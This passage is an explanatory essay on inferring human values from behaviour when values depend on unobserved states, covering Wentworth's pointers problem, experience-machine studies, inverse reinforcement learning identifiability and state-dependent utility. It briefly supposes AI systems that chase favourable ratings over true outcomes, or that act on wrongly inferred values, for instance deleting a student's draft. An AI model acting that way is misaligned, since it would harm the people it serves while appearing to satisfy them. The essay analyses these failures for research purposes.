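# Values that depend on unobserved states, and whether they can be learned from behaviour

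## What does it mean to value something that cannot be observed?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want, chiefly from their choices and ratings, so that a computer system can act on it. AI researchers study it because nobody can write down everything that people care about. One difficulty is that people care about facts they cannot check, such as whether strangers are happy, or whether a mechanic fixed the brakes or only said so. Their choices depend on what they believe about such facts, and look the same whether those beliefs are true or false.

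In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a person who hopes that somebody who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. Wentworth's later review of the essay adds the case of a customer who pays someone to etch a name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a worker took the plaque off at the last minute, the customer might never find out. Neither person may ever learn whether they got what they wanted, yet there seems to be a plain fact about whether they did.

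### The basic terms

A woman's father lives alone in another country, and she talks to him by telephone once a week. The *state* is how the world, or the modelled part of it, actually is, whether or not anyone sees it. In this example, the state is whether the father is well. An *observation* is what someone perceives of the state, which for the daughter is only what she hears on the telephone. Her father's health is for her a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that she never observes directly and has to infer, perhaps from how cheerful he sounds or how often he repeats himself. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Hers might give 10 if he is well, 4 if he is ill and has a nurse, and 0 if he is ill and alone.

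*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers values from actions. Given a record of the daughter's flights, calls and payments, a program would search for a reward function that explains them, assuming that she is pursuing it. *Reward* is the value assigned to a single step or state, and *return* is the sum of rewards over a whole sequence of events, sometimes with later rewards given less weight.

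People do not always pick the option they value most, so researchers often assume *Boltzmann-rational choice*, a model in which people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises smoothly in the difference in value. For two options *a* and *b* the rule is

P(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(*a*) − U(*b*)])),

where U is utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With β = 1, the daughter hires a nurse she values one unit above the rival 73% of the time. If the gap is three units, the figure is 95%.

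*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI system using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons or ratings of its behaviour. Suppose an AI system arranged the father's care and wrote the daughter a weekly report. She would compare pairs of reports, engineers would fit a reward model to her choices, and training would favour whatever behaviour that model scored highly. The father's health would affect training only to the extent that it showed in the reports.

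### An agent whose utility depends on latent variables

Wentworth's stand-in for a human being is an idealised one, with none of the usual human errors of reasoning. The agent has a causal model of the world: a diagram of variables, X, with arrows running from causes to effects and probabilities attached. It revises its beliefs by the rules of probability as observations come in, and it chooses the action *a* that maximises

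E[u(X) | do(*a*)].

Here u is the utility function and E is an average over the possible values of X, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The term do(*a*) means that the agent works out what would follow if it set the action itself, without treating the action as evidence of what caused it.

Most of the variables in X are latent. Even ordinary objects are latent, because the eye receives light and the viewer infers the tree or the car from it. People's values concern trees, cars and other people far more than patterns of light, so u takes latent variables as its inputs.

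The formula contains two quantities that are easy to confuse. The *true utility*, u(X), is the utility of the way things actually are. The *estimated utility*, E[u(X)], is the average, and the agent must base its choices on it. Suppose the customer buying the plaque values having the name on the spacecraft at 10 and its absence at 0, and subtracts the price. A careful engraver charges 3 and will do the job with probability 0.95, while a cheap one charges 1 and will do it with probability 0.6. The estimated utilities are 6.5 and 5, so the customer hires the careful engraver. The true utility will be either 7 or −3, but the customer's estimate will stay at 6.5 for life because no news comes back from the spacecraft.

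Now suppose the engraver leaves the name off and sends a forged photograph, which raises the customer's confidence to 0.99. The estimate rises to 6.9, but the true utility is −3. Anyone who studied this customer's choices, or asked for a rating out of ten, would record a success.

It is natural to think of utility as something one finds out in the end, as a diner finds out whether the meal was good. Wentworth points out that nothing in the mathematics requires this. The inputs to u are random variables in the agent's model, and the agent may never learn their values. (Whether a true utility exists at all is less clear when a latent variable matches nothing in the world, which is part of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem.)

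An agent of this kind can also value things that it never thinks about. That sounds odd, because a utility function covering everyone alive would have billions of inputs and no human head could work through them. Wentworth borrows the answer from computer programming, where *lazy evaluation* means storing a rule for producing a list, even an infinite one, and computing an entry only when some other step needs it. Let utility be a sum with one term for each person,

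u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …,

and let the decision at hand affect only X₃. Every other term is the same whichever option the agent takes, so those terms cancel, and the agent need only compare the expected value of f(X₃) under each option. It never adds up how good the whole world is. Wentworth's example is a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness Wentworth values and whom Wentworth never has to consider, since no ordinary decision affects that person in a predictable way. The value is there in the rule even if the thought never occurs, though it follows that choices may carry no trace of what a person feels about people they will never meet.

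The terms cancel only if the utility is a sum. When the value of one thing depends on another, the agent has to consider both. A blanket is worth less to someone who already owns three, so a donor choosing what to send must consider what the recipient already has as well as how cold it is. Lazy evaluation still lets the agent ignore most of the world in such cases, though somewhat less than when the utility is a sum.

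### Hidden from whom?

A fact can be hidden from one party but visible to another, and what a learning system can do about it depends on who can observe it. Three cases recur throughout the subject.

In the mildest case, the fact is *hidden from the learner but not from the person*. A commuter walks past the bus stop because she has read that the drivers are on strike. A program that records only her route might infer that she dislikes buses. She could correct this mistake in a sentence.

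The daughter with the distant father is in a different position, because the fact is *hidden from the person* whose values are in question. Wentworth mentions a similar case, a smiling face that is really a grimace. Asking the daughter more questions would clarify what she believes but reveal nothing about her father. Other people, such as the nurse, may know how he is, and so may the AI system that arranged the care, but they may not share her values.

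Finally, a fact may be *hidden from everyone, or ill-defined*. Once the spacecraft has gone and the engraver has died, nobody can find out whether the name is on the plaque, even though there is a true answer. Wentworth's harder example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts do not exist, better instruments would have nothing to detect, and it is unclear what a helpful system should do. These are different problems, but more data will not solve either of them.

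Who a fact is hidden from depends on time and circumstance. On the day of the launch, the engraver still knew what was on the plaque, so the fact was hidden only from the customer.

### Do people value states, or only experiences?

All of this assumes that people want the unobserved outcome itself. A sceptic could say that the plaque customer wants a pleasant belief and the daughter wants peace of mind. If that were right, people's utility would depend only on their own experience, which they can observe far better than the fates of others. Most of the hidden facts would then be hidden only from the learner.

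Some philosophers hold a view of this kind about welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. According to *mental-state theories*, something can be good or bad for a person only if it affects their consciousness, as Lorenzo Buscicchi explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. Another version holds that a person benefits from *believing* that a desire has come true, whether or not it has, which would mean that the forged photograph benefited the customer.

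The standard argument against these theories comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, Nozick made the choice permanent and added that users forget having entered, so that knowing the source of their pleasures doesn't spoil them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

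Slides by Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument in steps. Most reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality to the machine. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. An opponent of hedonism then infers from what people value to what is valuable, and concludes that reality is good for people. Value learning does not need that last inference. Even a hedonist can accept that most people want contact with reality while holding that it does them no good.

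Buscicchi quotes participants who refused the experience machine because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher who wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Such replies contaminate a test of hedonism because they concern morality rather than the respondent's own good, but they are close to ideal as evidence about what people value. The philosopher cares how the husband and son actually fare, so a convincing simulation of them would not be enough.

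Other replies are more damaging. Dan Weijers gave 79 people Nozick's 1974 wording, and only 16% said they would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused had rejected some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers judged that another 10%, who found the machine scary or unnatural, had overactive imaginations, and 9% said that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version allows, would be depressing. If these three groups do not overlap, excluding them leaves about 39 refusals for every 100 participants, still clearly more than the 16 acceptances. Some of the excluded answers were moral objections, which should be counted.

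#### The status quo objection

Felipe De Brigard suggested instead that people who refuse the machine may be attached to the life they have. Psychologists call this *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer the current situation because people weigh the losses from leaving it more heavily than the gains. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard tested the idea by reversing the scenario. A Mr Smith comes to your door and tells you that your brain has been in an experience machine by mistake, and that your whole life so far is the product of a program. You can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to your real life.

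De Brigard gave undergraduates with no background in philosophy three versions of Nozick's story in which they were already in the machine. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their life outside, 13% when they would be a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) describes a further experiment in which De Brigard said only that life outside was not at all like their life so far, and 59% stayed in the machine. De Brigard concluded that the usual reaction to Nozick's story should not be treated as evidence that people value being in touch with reality. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion as another possible influence on people's choices.

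Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports only 24 students for each version, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. Some accounts, including Buscicchi's, present the 13% figure as the result of the reversed story in general, but it comes from the prison version alone.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed story is flawed too, because it makes the machine the status quo and so the same bias now favours staying in it. This makes the students who left the surprising ones. In the version without details, about half gave up everything familiar for a life they knew nothing about. Someone who cared only about experience had little reason to do that, except perhaps the hope of a better life, but students promised a far richer life in Monaco left at no higher rate. Attachment to the status quo probably explains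 much of the difference between responses to Nozick's story and De Brigard's, but it does not explain why these students left.

Weijers tried to remove bias towards either reality or the machine from the experience machine thought experiment. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently and will not remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and society and say which choice was best for Boris. About 55% of the 82 participants chose the machine.

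The share of people favouring the machine was about 40 percentage points higher with the Boris story than with Nozick's wording. Weijers attributed 16 points of the rise to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and the last 12 to balancing the status quo. Weijers tentatively put the effect of status quo bias at 25 points, roughly the sum of the last two steps. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014) concludes that the improved story gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

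#### What the choice of a machine reveals

Rowland replies to Weijers that Boris's two lives differ in more than their contact with reality, because life in the machine is also vastly more enjoyable. A participant who isn't a hedonist could give reality some weight, give pleasure more, and so choose the machine for Boris. De Brigard's figures fit this reading, since 87% stayed connected when the alternative was prison and only 50% when it was Monaco. Choosing the machine shows only that the extra pleasure outweighed reality in that trade.

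Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said that Boris should choose the real life. Eight chose the machine, but the explanations of seven of them showed that they had ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

Buscicchi thinks the study is badly compromised because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 described the choice as indifferent in their written explanations. A harder objection to answer is that people give up nothing by choosing reality in this story, so anyone less than certain that hedonism is true has a reason to choose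 it, much as one accepts a free ticket to a play one may not attend. Philosophers call this the *freebie problem*. The study is still good evidence that most people give contact with reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

To measure how much people value living in reality, a thought experiment has to make them give something up for it. Weijers ran one in 2018 with 140 Americans, who were offered life in an experience machine. It promised far more enjoyment than ordinary life and freedom from illness and disability, but 58% still refused. Weijers then told another 101 people that their families and frids had all entered machines of their own, and refusals fell to 32%. It seems that people had refused partly because they wanted to be with the real people they knew, rather than the machine's improved copies. But life outside the machine is also lonelier once family and friends have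 left, so a hedonist would predict the same fall.

In surveys reported in *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29% accepted a machine, 53% a pill that gave pleasant experiences without replacing the world around the user, and 89% a pill that improved the user's actual abilities. Acceptance was higher when the device interfered less with the person's dealings with the world. Buscicchi objects that the pleasure pill raises a separate question, whether feelings ought to fit their circumstances, and a pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes.

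People disagreed in every one of these surveys. Among the 140 people in the 2018 study, those with a keen interest in virtual reality and those who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. Weijers had tested many traits and had not yet corrected for their number, so these links may be due to chance. The 42% to 58% split itself is much more certain, and it means that a system cannot assume it knows how much a given person would give up to have the real thing rather than a perfect imitation.

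## How much do choices reveal when nothing is hidden?

Even if a person and a learning system can both see the whole state and know how actions change it, and the system can watch the person forever, the system cannot always work out what the person values. A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely, up to differences that do not matter for the purpose. The *ambiguity* is the set of differences between reward functions that unlimited data would leave unresolved. Some ambiguity remains even when nothing is hidden, and any problems that hidden facts cause add to it.

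In this literature, an *environment* is a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *policy* gives the action a person takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. With monthly steps and γ = 0.5, next month's pleasure counts half as much as this month's.

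The crudest ambiguity comes from indifference. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. A learner that looks for rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal will always find that "this person cares about nothing" fits what the person did, as Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They require an algorithm to succeed only with people who care about something, because an indifferent person might act exactly like someone with strong preferences. They also disregard differences in the unit and zero point of rewards. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices, in every environment, as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

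Boltzmann-rational choice removes the problem of indifference, because a person with a constant reward would pick every option equally often, but a subtler problem remains.

### Potential shaping

*Potential shaping* changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then add the discounted potential of each state the person enters and subtract the potential of each state she leaves:

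R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *a* is the action and *s*′ the state that follows. Over a long course of events, what she gains on entering a state cancels what she loses on leaving it. Only the potential of the starting state survives in the return, and she cannot change where she started.

Suppose a woman decides each month whether to live in the city or at the coast, with γ = 0.5. Her reward function could be R or R′, which is formed from R by giving the coast a potential of 4 and the city a potential of 0.

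| What she does this month | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the city | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to the coast | 1 | 3 |
| Stays at the coast | 1 | −1 |
| Moves back to the city | 0 | −4 |

Under R she simply likes the coast. Under R′ she loves arriving there, mildly dislikes being there, and hates leaving. Yet the best plan is the same. Starting from the city, moving at once and staying for good has a return of 2 under both functions (1 + ½ + ¼ + … and 3 − ½ − ¼ − …), while putting off the move by a month has a return of 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she will move this month with probability 73% under either function. Once she is at the coast, staying has a return 1 higher than leaving and coming back, again under both functions. Her choice probabilities are therefore the same under R and R′ in both places, so no record of her moves, however long, could show which function is hers.

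The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in a standard model of choice, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity of this kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding result for IRL, and Kang (2026) restates both in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Their setting is *entropy-regularised*, which means that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. The result is a forward-looking version of Boltzmann-rational choice. Economists reach the same formula by supposing that the appeal of each option fluctuates at random, in a way only the chooser can feel. If the learner knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, two reward functions on states and actions produce the same policy exactly when, for some Φ,

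r₁(*s*, *a*) − r₂(*s*, *a*) = γE[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*).

This is because choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of that advantage comes now and how much later. Cao and colleagues also count what is missing. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, and *n* remain free, one for each state. The woman at the coast has four unknown rewards and two observable probabilities, so the learner can set two potentials freely. These counts assume finitely many states, but *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states.

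If a person never made mistakes, far more possible rewards would be consistent with her choices. If one action is always best in a given state, any positive reward for that action, with zero for the others, would explain why she chooses it. Mistakes are informative because people make them more often when less is at stake.

Econometricians usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the modeller already knew what a new engine cost. Kang shows that such an *anchor action* makes all the other rewards identifiable. For the woman in the example, it would be enough to know that she gets 0 from staying in the city and 0 from moving back to it, which rules out R′. But we could not learn this from her behaviour, and a wrong anchor would fit her moves as well as the right one.

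### What comparisons add

RLHF uses comparisons where IRL uses actions. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the formula for choice probabilities also works in reverse. Someone who prefers one course of events to another with probability *p* must assign them returns that differ by

(1/β) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With β = 1, a preference of 73% means a difference of 1, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. An even split means no difference. The learner has to know β, because at β = 2 the same 73% would mean a difference of only a half. But a mistake about β only changes the unit for the whole reward function.

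*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that how much choices reveal depends on what the person compares. If she compares only whole courses of events, from beginning to end, her choices can't rule out shaping that gives every possible starting state the same potential, because it shifts the return equally on both sides of each comparison. If she also compares fragments, her choices do rule out shaping. For example, when the woman chooses between a month of staying at the coast and a month of staying in the city, she picks the coast 73% of the time under R and the city 73% of the time under R′. She must judge the month itself and ignore where it leaves her, which may be a lot to ask. Comparing single steps with nothing happening at all, though an odd question to put to anyone, would settle even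 the zero point and leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined.

These results depend heavily on the form of the mistakes. A person who ranked everything perfectly would reveal less, because she would give only the order of the outcomes and not the distances between them. If she ranks three outcomes as bad, middling and good, their values could be 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. An even gamble between bad and good is worth 5, so she should take it over the middling outcome in the first case and refuse it in the second. Her mistakes might also follow a different pattern from the one assumed. If she took more care over familiar questions, for example, the learner would mistake that care for strength of preference.

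### When does the ambiguity matter?

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues apply this test to many combinations of data and use, and the outcome depends mostly on whether the environment changes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function learned from Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, provided the system acts in the environment in which it learned. The system would then help the woman in the same way whether it believed R or R′ about her. Optimal behaviour is enough to find the best policy but generally not to rank the others. This matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy, and what the system does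 then depends on how the others are ranked.

Suppose the woman becomes more patient, and γ rises to 0.9. Moving to the coast for good has a return of 10 under R but −6 under R′, because the small monthly dislike in R′ now adds up to more than the joy of arriving. Under R′, staying in the city is therefore better. A system that learned R′ from her behaviour when she was impatient, and used it to plan for her once she was patient, would keep her away from the coast even though she loves it there.

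A change in the odds can be just as damaging. A gardener can leave a bed empty, which is worth 4 to her, or plant a packet of seeds that come up red or white with equal probability. She may value red flowers at 10 and white ones at 0, or the reverse. Either way the packet is worth 5 on average, so she plants it, and the learner cannot infer from her choice which colour she prefers. If the next packet comes up red nine times in ten, it is worth 9 to her if she prefers red but only 1 if she prefers white, so the learner cannot tell whether she should plant it or leave the bed empty.

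Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem for the usual models of behaviour. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some reward function that fits the data is as far from the true one as the paper's measure of distance allows. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions make no difference. These are worst-case results, and an algorithm need not choose such a bad reward function. The result about transition probabilities also relies on letting reward depend on how chance turns out, as it does in the flower example. Still, people mostly want to learn values in order to use them in new environments, where the guarantee fails.

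### Watching the person in several environments

The same changes that make a learned reward function unsafe can also expose its errors. The woman would go to the coast at γ = 0.9 if her reward were R and stay in the city if it were R′, so anyone who saw her in both periods of her life could tell which reward was right. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for recovering the reward from two experts who share it but act in different environments. A shared reward is a strong requirement, because a woman who becomes more patient may also come to like the sea less.

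Amin and Singh let the learner design the environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It might value only *x*, or it might also value a square *y* on the way. Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. It can also show how much the agent values *y* relative to *x*, for example if the agent goes to *y* instead when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four.

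If the experimenter can arrange any transitions at all, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between pairs. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at a 70% chance of the best state, the current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Nobody can rearrange a human life this way, but just moving the walls of a maze helps. In simulated mazes with a top reward of 10, the best method that used only one environment was wrong by more than 5 about the reward of at least one square.

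### Is it the values or the planning?

Every result so far assumes a rule that connects values to choices, such as Boltzmann-rational choice. People procrastinate, panic and forget, and nobody knows the rule they follow. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer the rule along with the values.

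They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which takes in a reward function and puts out a policy. All the person's skill and all their biases belong to the planner. The learner sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. The woman who moves to the coast and stays there might be any of these people:

- a competent planner who likes the coast;
- a perfectly perverse planner who hates the coast and always does the opposite of what would serve her;
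- a creature of habit who would do this whatever she wanted, and who wants nothing;
- someone who takes whatever action pays best at once, and whose only reward is for doing exactly what she does.

Any reward function will fit, given a suitable planner. A system that tried to help her on this basis could do very badly. Whatever it did, under some reward function that fits, it would fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

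When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But the creature of habit and the person who likes doing whatever she does each add only a few lines of code to the policy, so these absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse planner either, because a sensible explanation becomes a perverse one with only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function.

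A sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of what those people valued must state how far the digits moved each price, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a reasonable choice, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine such details. The claim that the sensible account is longer is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. The reversal of values does not depend on this conjecture, and it is the most worrying case. A system that accepted the reversed values would predict the woman perfectly and work to keep her from the coast.

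### Can anything separate them?

More environments helped with shaping, but they do not help here, because a perverse planner with reversed values behaves the same as a competent planner with the original values in every possible environment. Learning the values from behaviour therefore requires some limit on what the planner can be.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two such limits. In the first, they learned the planner from tasks where the person's rewards were known, then used it to infer rewards in other tasks. In the second, they started with a near-optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the data. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

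They tested the methods on twelve simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. Half of the agents also acted with random noise. A neural network served as the planner. The table shows how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward function, averaged over the agents.

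| How the learner treated the planner | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that it was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed that it was Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started near optimal, then learned planner and rewards together | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. Without any limit on the planner, the method learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, although it predicted their actions better than the other methods did. In new grids it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, against 62% for the method that used known rewards. Success at predicting people's actions is therefore poor evidence that a system has understood their values.

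Learning the biases had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. An exact planner that assumed rationality beat the known-rewards method on all six agents without noise, obtaining 98% against 87% for the optimal agent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for the noisy agents, since the exact planner did worse on five of those six and obtained only 9% in two cases. None of the agents was human, and people may well have different biases in different tasks.

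Someone also has to supply the known rewards, and cannot infer them from behaviour without having already solved the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. These assumptions concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot establish them. People must make some normative assumptions too, since they judge one another's motives all the time and often agree.

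Weak assumptions go a long way. Few would object to assuming that people usually serve their own ends better than chance would, and that alone removes the perverse planner. Choosing between two sensible accounts is harder. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would infer that the student misjudged the work. A system that instead put everything down to a taste for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the fun could begin again. (What happens when the learner uses a *misspecified model*, one that cannot match the person under any setting, is a subject in itself.)

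Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the decision as well as at its result. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the cards, which make it very likely that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and is going by his confidence, which she takes as a sign that he has the tens. She reasons competently in both cases, and makes the same call with opposite values because her beliefs about Bob's cards differ. An observer could tell which case was true by reading the procedure in her head, if they knew which part of it stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner. It would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she had seen Bob's cards, because the observer would then know what she believed about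 them.

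## Can choices separate what a person wants from what the person believes?

A learner who watches people act on things they cannot see, as in Alice's poker game, has to infer both their beliefs and their values from the same choices. The traditional way to measure belief is to offer bets. A woman who will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains seems to think that rain is 30% likely. But this inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If the value of the same prize depends on which state is actual, which economists call *state-dependent utility*, bets no longer measure belief.

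### Two women who make the same choice

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a woman whose husband has been left completely paralysed by a neurological condition and may or may not recover within a year. Suppose an insurer offers her a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. How likely does she think it is that he will stay paralysed?

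If he does, the policy leaves her $90,000 better off, and if he recovers it leaves her $10,000 worse off. For simplicity, assume that she is neutral about risk. Let *q* be the probability she gives to paralysis, and let *k* be the worth of a dollar to her if he recovers, divided by its worth if he stays paralysed. Since she is indifferent,

90*q* = 10*k*(1 − *q*).

If money is worth the same to her in both states, *k* is 1 and *q* is 10%. But perhaps she would enjoy money three times as much if her husband were well, in which case *q* is 25%. Or she might need more money to pay for his care if he stayed paralysed. If that made a dollar worth three times as much to her, *q* would be just under 4%.

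Two women can respond to the offer in the same way and still need opposite advice. Suppose the first gives paralysis a 10% chance and values money equally whether or not her husband recovers, while the second gives it a 25% chance and values money three times as much if her husband recovers. An adviser knows that the true chance is 15% for both husbands. The first woman should buy the policy, which gains her $5,000 on average (0.15 × 90,000 − 0.85 × 10,000). The second should not, because each dollar she loses if her husband recovers counts three times, which makes her average loss equivalent to $25,500, against an average gain of $13,500.

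The adviser could avoid the problem by telling both women that the chance is 15%. If they believed it, the first would buy and the second would decline, and their answers would reveal how they value money. This would not work if they distrusted the adviser, or if nobody knew the true chance.

### Why more bets do not help

It might seem that the adviser only needs to offer the women a wider range of bets. To see why this fails, let μ(*s*) be the probability a person gives to state *s*, and let uₛ(*x*) be the utility of receiving *x* in that state. A bet *f* that pays *f*(*s*) in state *s* has expected utility

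Σ μ(*s*) uₛ(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Take any other set of probabilities, ν(*s*), that gives every state some chance, and multiply the utility in each state by the ratio of the old probability to the new one:

vₛ(*x*) = [μ(*s*) / ν(*s*)] uₛ(*x*).

When we work out the expected utility of *f* with the new probabilities and the new utilities, ν(*s*) cancels:

Σ ν(*s*) vₛ(*f*(*s*)) = Σ μ(*s*) uₛ(*f*(*s*)).

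Every bet therefore has the same expected utility as before. The two women are an example of this rescaling, as long as we measure the second woman's utility in suitable units.

| | If he recovers: probability × worth of a dollar | If he stays paralysed: probability × worth of a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Second woman | 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.90 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 |

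Their choices depend only on the products, which are equal. (Adding a constant to every utility in one state would not affect their choices either, so bets also fail to show how much they value the recovery itself.)

Mistakes don't help the learner here, although they gave it useful information when nothing was hidden. A Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities depend on expected utilities. These are the same for both women, so they would make the same mistakes equally often.

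Watching how they respond to news doesn't help either. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, point out that if two such people learn the same fact and update correctly, they will go on choosing alike. Suppose a scan is three times as likely to look bad if the husband will stay paralysed. After a bad scan, the first woman's probability that he will stay paralysed rises from 10% to 25%, and the second's from 25% to 50%. Both would now pay up to $25,000 for the policy.

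Researchers often pay people to state their probabilities accurately. Under a *quadratic scoring rule*, a person receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error, so a risk-neutral person does best by being honest. Tsakas shows that this result also depends on money being worth the same to the person in every state. The second woman minds a penalty three times as much if her husband recovers, so she shifts her answer towards recovery and reports a 10% chance of paralysis, as the first woman does. She might have answered more accurately if she had not been paid. Economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices because they want the beliefs people are ready to act on.

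None of this matters to someone who only wants to predict which insurance the women will buy. An insurer who wrongly assumed that money was worth the same to the second woman in both states would still predict her choices perfectly. But the insurer would go wrong if it used the 10% figure for anything else, such as guessing whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Tsakas gives an example from health policy, where researchers have combined women's expectations of becoming pregnant with their choices of contraceptive to infer how they value pregnancy, and hence how they would respond to new policies. Women have a stake in whether they get pregnant, so paying them for accurate predictions could distort the expectations they report and therefore the values researchers infer.

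### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities. These probabilities are unique only if utility is the same function of the prize in every state. In a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and asked whether the man's bets would reveal what he thinks of her chances.

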